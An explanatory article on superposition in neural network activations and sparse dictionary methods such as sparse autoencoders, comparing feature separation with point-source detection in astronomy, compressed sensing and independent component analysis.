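# Sparse dictionary methods for separating overlapping features in neural activations, and the comparison with point-source detection

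## Features, activations and superposition

Sparse dictionary methods break down the internal activity of an artificial neural network into simpler parts. A network computes long lists of numbers as it runs, and these methods rewrite such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set called the dictionary. The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, is itself a small neural network. Researchers apply these methods mainly to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out which properties of a text a model represents. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computation inside a network produces its behaviour. Astronomers have long had a similar problem. A telescope blurs each star into a spot and neighbouring spots overlap, so astronomers have to work out which few stars, at which brightness, would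 produce the image.

### Features as directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of m numbers called the activation vector. This vector is a point in m-dimensional space. In large models, m is commonly in the thousands.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that, in large language models, those numbers rarely seem to track one recognisable property of the text each. Many neurons, the individual units of a layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. One neuron might be active both on French prose and on lists of chemical names. Researchers therefore look for properties in combinations of neurons, the simplest of which is a direction in the activation space.

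A feature is a property that the network itself represents. Elhage and colleagues had no definition that fully satisfied them, and wrote with this one in mind: a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron of its own. In the simplest model each feature has a direction, and the activation vector h is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input, zero when the property is absent. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, is linear. The idea is familiar from word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out near "queen".

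To read feature i back out, one takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h extends in that direction:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + (the sum over all other features j of fⱼ × wᵢ·wⱼ)

The term fᵢ is the signal, and everything after it is interference, the false signal from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. If all the directions are perpendicular, every wᵢ·wⱼ is zero and the readout is exact. But a space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap. This condition is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder, a procedure that recovers feature strengths from h, recover each one to within a stated tolerance. Without this requirement, any set of overlapping directions would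 count as superposition.

When n unit vectors share m dimensions and n is greater than m, at least one pair must have a dot product of at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) in absolute value. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) applies this classical bound to language models. When n is much larger than m, the bound is about 1/√m, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The number of directions that fit with only slight overlaps grows exponentially with m, but these overlaps add up when many features are active together.

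### Three features in a plane

The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) at 120 degrees to one another. Every pair has a dot product of −0.5. Its magnitude equals the bound above for three directions in a plane, so no other arrangement has a smaller worst overlap. Feature strengths are zero or positive. The decoder takes the activation's dot product with each direction and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

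| Feature strengths | Activation vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Two equally strong features are each recovered at half strength, because each subtracts half its value from the other. If the weaker feature has less than half the strength of the stronger, it disappears, like a faint star beside a bright one. When all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel.

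Of these cases, only the cancellation cannot be undone. When two features are active, anyone who knows that at most two are active can solve for both strengths exactly from the vector, because any two of the directions are linearly independent. Sparse recovery theory gives general guarantees of this kind. When all three features are active at equal strength, h is the same zero vector that an empty input produces, and as Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can tell the two apart.

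Separation therefore depends on the features being sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose each of the three features is active independently on 1 input in 100. Then about 99 percent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the decoder makes no error on them. Separation fails when all three are active at once, which happens on one input in a million. If each feature were active half the time, it would happen on one input in eight.

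The same arithmetic explains why sharing a dimension can reduce error. Shi and colleagues consider two on-off features that must be stored in one dimension, each active with probability p. A network could use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, at an average squared error of p. Or it could store one feature as +1 and the other as −1, which fails only when both are active and cancel, at an average squared error of 2p². Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. This advantage requires a nonlinear decoder, because the best linear readout of the shared dimension never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse they are.

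### What the toy models showed

Such arrangements are possible, but training does not necessarily find them. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the modern notion of superposition appeared in early studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, but no one demonstrated it unambiguously in a trained network until 2022.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Each of n feature values was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the n values into m numbers and then reconstruct them, using the same directions in reverse, a learned constant for each feature, and a ReLU. Errors on more important features counted more heavily.

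With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were dense, but kept more than five when they were sparse. As sparsity rose, the less important features entered superposition first, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and the most important ones followed. A larger run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results. When the learned constant was slightly negative, it removed small positive interference that the ReLU alone would have let through.

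With two features and one dimension, the best solution changed abruptly from dropping a feature to sharing the dimension as sparsity and importance crossed a boundary. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small regular figures, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. By this accounting, a feature in an opposite pair occupies half a dimension, one in a triangle two thirds, and one in a pentagon two fifths. The triangle is the 120-degree arrangement above. It loses the combination of all three features at once, which is also the rarest combination in sparse data. Elhage and colleagues thought the figures too elegant to be entirely general and suspected that they came partly from the toy setting.

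The networks gave correlated features, those that tended to occur together, perpendicular directions when there was room. When there wasn't, they placed these features side by side, and in the tightest cases they merged a pair into one direction for their sum. Features that never occurred together readily shared space, often in opposite directions. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input rose more than threefold.

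These results show that gradient training can produce superposition, but not how far it does so in a language model. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what would carry over. The experimenters built sparse, independent, linearly stored features into the data and trained the network only to reconstruct them. The experiments don't show whether the properties of natural language take that form.

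### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two features in two dimensions each lie along the axis of one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron carry 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and a dot product along each direction recovers its feature exactly. There are as many dimensions as features, and nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, while polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes.

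In some parts of a model, the coordinate axes have no special meaning. The main example is the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Rotating the whole space would leave the model's behaviour unchanged if the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match. There is therefore no reason to expect features there to line up with single coordinates, even if there are few of them.

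Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even in networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron and that training can preserve this arrangement. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from each of these causes.

### The evidence in language models

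The best quantitative evidence for superposition concerns the vocabulary. A language model must distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the final matrix, which converts activation vectors into scores for the next token. In four families of open models, they found that all the tokens are represented and that their directions overlap, which they call strong superposition. Their theory predicts that prediction error falls in inverse proportion to the width m, because the average squared overlap between crowded directions falls as 1/m. The fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This is good evidence about the final matrix, but as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not cover the intermediate layers, where the more abstract features would be, and the fit does not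 show that overlap causes the error.

The evidence inside the network is less direct. In a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, described in the same survey, single neurons in early layers fired on a particular compound word but also on unrelated word sequences, while the sum of three such neurons isolated the compound almost perfectly. Features in superposition should produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues noted that they had not shown that there were more features than neurons.

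*Representational Capacity* (2026) treats sparse autoencoder results as direct evidence that features overlap, because the autoencoders find many more meaningful directions than there are dimensions. The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, which weakens this inference, since the number of directions found is not a count of what the network contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A decisive test would start from an independently justified list of more features than the layer has dimensions, and recover all of them from that layer to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network.

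*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) denies that real transformers, the type of network behind current language models, operate under the pressure that forces directions to overlap. It proposes that a feature can be a pattern of plus and minus signs over a few coordinates. Choosing two coordinates out of 1,000 and a sign for each gives about two million such patterns. But this count does not show that many patterns can be present together, since two patterns with opposite signs in the same coordinate exclude each other. The proposed method of detecting features by matching signs is also meant to work whether or not the directions overlap, so its success cannot rule out superposition.

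Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". That seems right, though the hypothesis is well supported.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A network may also contain more than features of this kind. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts correspond to directions in activation space, from a strong one, that all of them do. Researchers have read off and altered model behaviour along single directions, which supports the weak claim. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person could understand. Under this hypothesis, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

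Smith argued in 2024 that this is probably false. A system can behave as though it followed a rule without storing the rule anywhere. For example, a chess program that searches far ahead may choose a move because of the search as a whole, with no single internal quantity representing the reason. Stored rules also can't explain everything a system does, because some mechanism must eventually apply them without following another stored rule. A direction that is active on Arabic text shows that the network has recognised Arabic, but not how. On this view, features may often be by-products of the computation, and even a very long list of them could miss important parts of it.

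The reply gives up the strong claim. According to Shi and colleagues, superposition does not depend on it, because a statement about particular linear features needs only the weak version. Shortly before Smith's argument, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had loosened the idea in another way. It emphasizes that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and a feature that fills several dimensions can do both. If addition and scaling failed, much of the field would have to start again. The same note says that an imperfect theory can still be productive.

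Sparse dictionary methods can find the directions that exist in a model's activations without assuming that nothing else exists there. This is an adequate defence of the methods, but it is much less help to anyone who hopes to establish that a model is safe by listing its features and checking each one. The list would omit any tendency that belongs to the system as a whole, as the chess program's preference does.

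## Point-source detection and the separation of known signals

Dictionary methods have to find a network's feature directions and also work out which of them are active in a given activation vector. Astronomers looking at a field of stars usually have only the second problem, because they know what pattern a single star makes in their instrument. Their simpler case shows what separation requires at a minimum, since two explanations of the data that cannot be told apart when the patterns are known also cannot be told apart when the patterns have to be estimated.

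### The point-source model

Most stars are too far away for a telescope to resolve, so the shape of the spot each one makes depends on the instrument and not on the star. This shape is the point spread function. Schiebinger, Robeva and Recht (2015), in *Superresolution without Separation*, write an image of k such sources as

x(s) = c₁ψ(s, t₁) + c₂ψ(s, t₂) + … + cₖψ(s, tₖ)

Here x(s) is the light recorded at place s, tⱼ is the position of source j, and cⱼ > 0 is its brightness. The function ψ(s, t) gives the light that a source of brightness 1 at position t contributes at place s. The observer knows ψ but not the positions, the brightnesses or the number of sources. Neuroscientists use the same model to pick out the firing of single cells from electrode recordings, and chemists use it to split a spectrum into the signatures of different substances.

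A camera records x at m pixels, so the image and each blur pattern are vectors of m numbers. The equation then has the same form as the sum of feature directions that makes up an activation vector.

| Image of point sources | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Dimension |
| Blur pattern of a source at position tⱼ | Direction wᵢ of a feature |
| Position tⱼ | Which feature it is |
| Brightness cⱼ | Feature strength fᵢ |
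| Number of sources in the image | Number of features active on the input |
| Detector noise | Residual |

The residual is the part of the activation vector that the features do not account for. Shi and colleagues add it to the sum as a separate term r, so a dot product with wᵢ includes wᵢ·r as well as the signal and the interference.

In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic compared dictionary learning to a telescope through which researchers at first saw only the brightest stars. The faint stars in Olah's comparison are features that rarely occur, and the comparison does not include blur. In the table, brightness instead stands for the strength of a feature on one input, and blur stands for what makes directions overlap.

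### Two sources close together

In a one-dimensional image with the Gaussian blur ψ(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²), two blur patterns at distance D, each scaled to length 1, have the dot product exp(−D²/2). This overlap is 0.995 at distance 0.1, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.011 at distance 3.

A source of brightness 1 at position 0 and a source of brightness 0.5 at position 1 produce spots that merge into a single hump with no dip in the middle. Suppose the observer knows that sources can sit only at 0 and 1. The dot product of the image with the pattern at 0 is 1 + 0.5 × 0.607 = 1.30, and with the pattern at 1 it is 0.5 + 0.607 = 1.11. Interference makes both readings higher than the true brightnesses, the second by more than a factor of two.

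One remedy is to measure the brighter source first, subtract it, and then measure what remains. The observer records 1.30 at position 0, subtracts the pattern scaled by that amount, and finds 0.32 at position 1. The second estimate is too low because the first included some of the second source's light. Correcting each estimate in turn gives 1.11 and 0.43, then 1.04 and 0.48, and each round reduces the error to 37 percent of its previous value.

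Fitting both brightnesses together gives the answer in one step. If a and b are the two brightnesses, the readings give the equations a + 0.607b = 1.30 and 0.607a + b = 1.11. The only solution, up to rounding, is a = 1 and b = 0.5.

That worked because the observer knew the two possible positions. If sources can be at any multiple of 0.1, taking the brightest first fails at the first step, because the best single match has brightness 1.35 at position 0.3, where no source exists. After subtracting it, the observer finds the next best match at position 1.8, with brightness 0.12, and no source exists there either. The false source at 0.3 alone accounts for about 98 percent of the squared length of the image vector, so an observer who judged the result only by how well it reproduced the image would probably accept it.

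### Greedy search and basis pursuit

The procedure that failed here is matching pursuit. At each step it takes the dot product of the remaining signal with every direction in the dictionary, selects the direction with the largest product, and subtracts that component. A common variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits all the selected components jointly after each step. In the example, refitting would correct the brightnesses if the positions were right, but it would not remove a source from a wrong position.

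Radio astronomers have long used a closely related method called CLEAN, which Jan Högbom published in 1974. It finds the brightest point in the image, subtracts only a fraction of the blur pattern there, often about a tenth, and then searches again. Because each step is small, later steps can compensate for earlier ones. The search still begins in the same place, which is near 0.3 in the example.

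Greedy selection can suit hierarchical structure because, once a general component has been subtracted, a more specific one can stand out in the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that uses matching pursuit and recovered hierarchically organised features that standard designs missed. The same paper notes that a greedy search may miss the best overall solution and may be brittle under extreme noise. In small experiments on images of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that this design also handled overlapping directions that single-step encoders could not.

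Basis pursuit chooses all the strengths at once. Many combinations of dictionary directions reproduce the same vector, and basis pursuit selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, called the L1 norm. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but finding the smallest count can require trying an impractically large number of combinations. Minimising the L1 norm is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. For noisy data, a version called the LASSO allows some mismatch with the vector to make the sum smaller.

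The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section show how this works and why it matters that strengths cannot be negative. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87). The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, and every explanation of it has strengths (1 + t, 1 + t, t). Basis pursuit picks the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. If negative strengths are allowed, it sets t to −1 and explains the vector by feature 3 alone at strength −1, which gives a sum of 1, while the true explanation gives 2. If strengths must be zero or positive, t cannot be negative, so the sum is 2 + 3t and is smallest at t = 0, which is the true explanation.

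Non-negative basis pursuit therefore recovers both strengths exactly, whereas the ReLU decoder returned half of each. It also recovers the weaker feature of strength 0.4 that the ReLU decoder missed.

### How many dimensions separation needs

In 2006 Candès, Tao, Donoho and others founded the theory of compressed sensing by proving general guarantees for this kind of recovery. Suppose a dictionary has n directions in m dimensions. For some dictionaries with m of order k log(n/k), basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of at most k active features. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the number of possible ones.

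The guarantee requires the dictionary to have the restricted isometry property. Roughly, any small group of directions must behave almost as if they were perpendicular, so that no two sparse combinations produce nearly the same vector. Random directions have this property with high probability when m is large enough. Anyone applying the guarantee to a trained network would have to check that its dictionary has the property, and the triangle shows that well-spread directions are not sufficient.

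Checking only the largest overlap between pairs of features gives a much weaker guarantee. Shi and colleagues note that when features far outnumber dimensions, such proofs cover at most about √m active features in m dimensions, or about 64 in 4,096 dimensions. This limit comes from the proof technique, and recovery can still work well beyond it.

A network may not be able to use basis pursuit, though, because the next layer begins by taking dot products with fixed vectors, regardless of which features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes two claims that researchers often conflate. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a fixed dot product recovers each feature's strength to within a stated error.

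The vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that represents it. In the two-star example, call the blur patterns p₀ and p₁. The joint fit amounts to reading the first star with the vector 1.58p₀ − 0.96p₁, which is perpendicular to p₁, so the second star contributes nothing. Each reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's own two vectors are almost perpendicular while the directions of different features are almost parallel. Such cases are impossible if all the vectors have length 1 and the permitted error is small.

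When there are fewer dimensions than features, no choice of reading vectors removes all interference. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions keep it below a fixed tolerance ε for every combination of k features with strengths between −1 and 1. On the order of k² log n dimensions are enough. With that many, random directions can be found in which every pair overlaps by less than ε/k, so the errors from k active features add up to less than ε.

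The lower bound on m, of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k), nearly matches the upper bound. The proof uses a table of the dot products of all reading vectors with all feature directions, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank cannot exceed m. A theorem by Alon implies that if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interfere noticeably. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connections, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some reading vector to respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction, so activating those k together pushes the error past the tolerance.

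This bound still applies after adding a constant and a ReLU. Both preserve the order of the readings, so if they separated active from inactive features, a threshold on the dot product would too. The ReLU helped in the toy networks of the previous section by lowering the average error over sparse inputs, but Garg and colleagues require success on every combination, including the worst.

Language models may rarely meet the unlucky combinations. With random directions, the interference from different features partly cancels, and *The Ball and the Box* puts its typical size at √(k/m) for one readout. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this observation into a guarantee. Fix the set of active features, draw all n directions at random, and suppose that the strengths are at most 1 and do not depend on the directions. Without noise,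 every readout then stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

The width is again proportional to k. For 100,000 features with 20 active at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, which is within the range of real models. The random construction behind Garg and colleagues' upper bound, which covers all combinations of 20 features, needs about 88,000, close to the 100,000 that would give each feature its own dimension.

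The nearly quadratic bound shows that one-step readout from a layer of ordinary width cannot be guaranteed to succeed on every input, though it may still work in practice. Vompa's more favourable result depends on random directions, and trained directions are not random. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so the presence of one strengthens the readout of the other. This helps on ordinary text but hurts on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

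The distinction matters for sparse autoencoders because a standard one computes its latents in a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa argues that transformers can decode iteratively and so could pack features too densely for such an encoder to read. Failing to find a feature with a linear readout is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. But being able to store features more densely is not evidence that any trained model does so.

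### When close sources can be resolved

Compressed sensing helps less with star images than one would expect from the shared equation. Stars can be anywhere in an image, and two neighbouring positions produce almost the same blur pattern. A dictionary built from a fine grid of candidate positions therefore contains many nearly parallel directions, which the restricted isometry property rules out.

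*Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (Fernandez-Granda, 2015) shows that sparsity alone is then not enough. In some signal-processing problems, sources can have positive or negative amplitudes. With the Gaussian blur above, a source of +1 and a source of −1 that are 0.1 apart nearly cancel, leaving a signal of length only 0.1. Adding such a pair to an image therefore barely changes the data, even though it greatly changes the list of sources.

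Fernandez-Granda studies an instrument that removes all detail above a cut-off frequency f_c. For sources on an interval of length 1, with f_c at least 1,000, a version of basis pursuit that works on continuous positions recovers the sources exactly if they are at least 1.26/f_c apart. Earlier work required a separation of 2/f_c. In simulations, recovery failed near 1/f_c, and at a separation of 0.9/f_c two entirely different sets of sources produced almost identical data.

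Stars never have negative brightness, and with exact measurements this removes the limit. Schiebinger and colleagues proved that for Gaussian blur on a line, 2k + 1 exact samples determine k positive sources however close together they are, so five are enough for the two stars in the example. Their method minimises a weighted L1 norm. In *Sparse non-negative super-resolution*, Eftekhari, Tanner and colleagues (2019) then showed that the minimisation is unnecessary, because only one non-negative set of sources fits the samples. The false source at 0.3 fits 98 percent of the image, but with exact data the 2 percent it doesn't fit is enough to rule it out.

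Real measurements contain noise, which may be larger than the missing 2 percent. Separating the sources amplifies random errors even if the observer knows both positions. At distance 1, the error in each brightness is 1.26 times what it would be for an isolated source, and at distance 0.1 it is about ten times as large.

Sources are much harder to separate when their positions are unknown. *Multi-dimensional Sparse Super-resolution* (Poon and Peyré, 2017) reports that a convex method finds the right number of sources in a cluster of N positive sources on a line if the noise shrinks in proportion to t^(2N−1), where t is the cluster's width. Halving the width therefore requires noise eight times smaller for two sources and 32 times smaller for three.

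Eftekhari and colleagues bound the error of any non-negative solution that fits the data to within the noise. They measure error by how far brightness must move, and how much must be added or removed, to turn the solution into the true signal. With Gaussian blur and sufficiently separated sources, the error is at most proportional to the noise raised to the power 1/7, so halving this bound requires reducing the noise by a factor of 128. Actual errors may be much smaller, since the bound holds for every solution that fits. When sources are too close to separate, the data still approximately determine their combined brightness, but not how it is divided among them.

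The algorithm also affects how many sources appear. According to Poon and Peyré, restricting sources to a grid typically doubles their number in one dimension, because two neighbouring grid points share the light of a source that lies between them. Other algorithms add sources one at a time, much like matching pursuit. They can place a source at any position, and they then adjust the positions of those already found. A false source at 0.3 can then move towards a real one, which it cannot do in ordinary matching pursuit.

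Astronomers now also train neural networks to sharpen images. *Enhancing WISE Infrared Imaging to Spitzer Resolution Using Deep Learning Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a network trained on pairs of images of the same sky, one from a telescope with a blur 6.1 arcseconds wide and the other from a telescope with a blur of 1.7 arcseconds. It recovered the peaks of sources 3 to 5 arcseconds apart about four times better. It also sharpened faint sources, but amplified noise in doing so, so a sharp point in its output does not by itself prove that a star is there. The network replaces detail lost to the blur with detail typical of its training images.

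### Where the comparison fails

An astronomer can measure the blur from one isolated star and use the same pattern, with at most modest changes, across the image. Features in a network share no such pattern because each has its own direction, and 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions amount to about 410 million unknown numbers. The discussion above of separating features assumes that these directions are already known.

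Overlaps between sources also differ in structure from overlaps between features. In an optical image, overlap depends on distance, so each source overlaps strongly with a few neighbours and hardly at all with the rest. Features with positive strengths can cancel, as in the triangle, but positive sources cannot, because light only adds. The results on positive sources therefore do not carry over to an arbitrary dictionary. They rely on blur patterns being ordered along a line, or arranged in a grid in two dimensions, and a set of unrelated feature directions has no equivalent arrangement.

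Positions in an image form a continuum, whereas the simplest model of a network has a finite list of features. The network's features may be easier to separate, because if their directions are well spread, compressed sensing applies without the demanding separation limits. But some features may form continuous families, like the circle of weekdays, and Anthropic points out that nearby points in such a family are nearly parallel by definition. For these families, the blurred image is the better comparison, and a dictionary may split one family among several directions.

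A network might not contain discrete sources, just as part of the sky is diffuse gas. A program that can only place points will place them in the gas too. *Stable Super-Resolution of Images* (Eftekhari, Bendory and Tang, 2018) allows for this in its analysis of two-dimensional images. Its error bound has one term for noise, one for the separation between sources and one for how badly a few well-separated points approximate the true image. The last term can be large even without noise. Nobody knows how large it is for activation vectors, because measuring it would require knowing what the network represents.

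Astronomers can also check the sources they detect against higher-resolution observations. *Super-resolving Herschel* (2025) reports that, in simulated skies with known sources, more than 90 percent of the sources its method extracted above a certain brightness were real. It then compares its results for a real field with higher-resolution observations from another telescope. Researchers can similarly simulate activations with known features, but they have no higher-resolution instrument for checking the features they find in a language model.

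Researchers studying neural activations have far more data than astronomers, who may have only one image of a given field. A language model produces an activation vector for every token it processes, and all the vectors from one layer share the same feature directions. Different features are active in different combinations across millions of inputs, which makes it possible to estimate the directions themselves.

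## Learning the directions when the sources are unknown

The same problem arises in audio, where it is known as the cocktail party problem. Several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. The weights depend on where everyone is standing and are unknown. Recovering the separate voices from the recordings alone is called blind source separation.

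Without echoes and delays, the readings of m microphones at one moment form the vector h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, where fᵢ is the signal from speaker i and wᵢ lists how strongly that voice reaches each microphone. The same equation describes an activation vector. The order and scale of the sources can never be determined from the recordings, because renumbering the speakers, or doubling a voice and halving its weights, produces the same recordings.

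### Why Gaussian sources cannot be separated

Suppose two microphones record two speakers whose voices are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between the recordings gives some information about the weights. Whitening uses all of this information by applying a linear transformation that makes the recordings uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The whitened recordings then differ from the voices only by a rotation and perhaps a mirror flip, so the remaining task is to find the angle.

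If both voices follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the angle cannot be determined, even from unlimited recordings. The probability density of a pair (f₁, f₂) is then proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The plotted points therefore form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

Now suppose each speaker is silent 90 percent of the time and otherwise produces a signal of fixed size, positive or negative with equal probability. Then only one speaker is active in about 95 percent of the moments with any sound. The data points from these moments lie on two perpendicular lines, one for each speaker, and rotating the data also rotates the lines.

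Excess kurtosis measures this difference. For a quantity with mean zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally large. Each voice in the example has an excess kurtosis of 7. A reading taken at angle θ to the first voice's line has an excess kurtosis of 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which falls to 3.5 halfway between the lines. If the voices were Gaussian, it would be zero at every angle. Mixtures tend to be closer to Gaussian than the sources they combine, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the sources.

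### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for these directions. Its best-known algorithm is FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999. FastICA subtracts the mean, whitens the data, and then rotates the axes until the data's projections onto them are as non-Gaussian as possible. It usually measures non-Gaussianity with a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power, because a few extreme values can dominate a fourth power.

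FastICA returns at most m components from m microphones, because its axes must be perpendicular after whitening. It therefore cannot recover all three of the features at 120 degrees in a plane. If the three are equally common and equally strong, whitening leaves their angles unchanged, so at most one of FastICA's two perpendicular axes can line up with a feature.

ICA can still find part of what a language model represents. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that researchers had underrated the method because standard software works poorly on language-model activations. On GPT-2 Small, FastICA reached a stable solution in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling every activation vector to length 1, which limits the influence of a few extremely long ones, and by accepting a layer once 95 percent of its components had stabilised.

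Researchers fitted independent component analysis (ICA) to a million activation vectors per layer in three small open models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Readings along random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero, the value for a Gaussian. Directions from published sparse autoencoders scored higher, and ICA components scored highest. ICA components score high by design, so the autoencoder result is more informative. It shows that training for sparse reconstruction also leads to non-Gaussian directions.

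Annotators then examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model. They could describe 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. A second annotator tested those 127 descriptions on new prompts, some written to activate the component and some to leave it inactive, and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. One GPT-2 component responded strongly to "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" but hardly at all when "through" replaced it. The audit covered only ICA components, so it does not show how many random directions annotators could also have described plausibly.

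Liu and Han also used SAEBench, a set of tests for dictionary methods. At predicting a text's topic from a few components, ICA was competitive with published autoencoders and better than principal component analysis, which looks for directions of large variance. Deleting the components tied to one topic affected that topic more selectively with ICA than with the autoencoders, as long as the number deleted was small or moderate. The two methods found partly different directions. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity with the nearest autoencoder direction was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the model.

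Independent component analysis (ICA) learns interpretable directions well with no more components than the layer has dimensions, so finding such directions is not, alone, good evidence of superposition. But if a layer does hold more features than dimensions, standard ICA must miss some of them.

### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced a method without this limit in 1996, as a model of vision. Their method, sparse coding, searched for a set of patterns that could be combined a few at a time to rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph. The patterns it learned were mostly short edges at particular orientations, much like the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

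In the notation for activation vectors, a common form of sparse coding chooses directions dᵢ and, for each input, strengths zᵢ that minimise

‖h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

added up over all inputs. The first term measures reconstruction error, the second is the L1 norm from basis pursuit, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise the method could make the penalty as small as it liked by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

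The number of directions can exceed the number of dimensions because sparse inputs occupy only a small part of the space. Suppose that features in a three-dimensional space always occur in pairs. Inputs containing features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs containing features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1, even though no input contains that feature alone. Enough different pairs can determine many more than three directions in this way. But if features 1 and 2 occur only together, the data determine their plane but not the two directions within it.

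### K-SVD

Dictionary learning is the general name for estimating the directions and the strengths together. Classical methods alternate between the two, because each is easier to find when the other is fixed. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, repeats two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed. For each activation vector, choose at most k directions and their strengths, for example by matching pursuit.
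2. Update the directions one at a time. Collect the activation vectors that use a given direction, subtract what all the other directions contribute to them, and find the one direction, with new strengths, that best fits the remainders. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives this best fit exactly.

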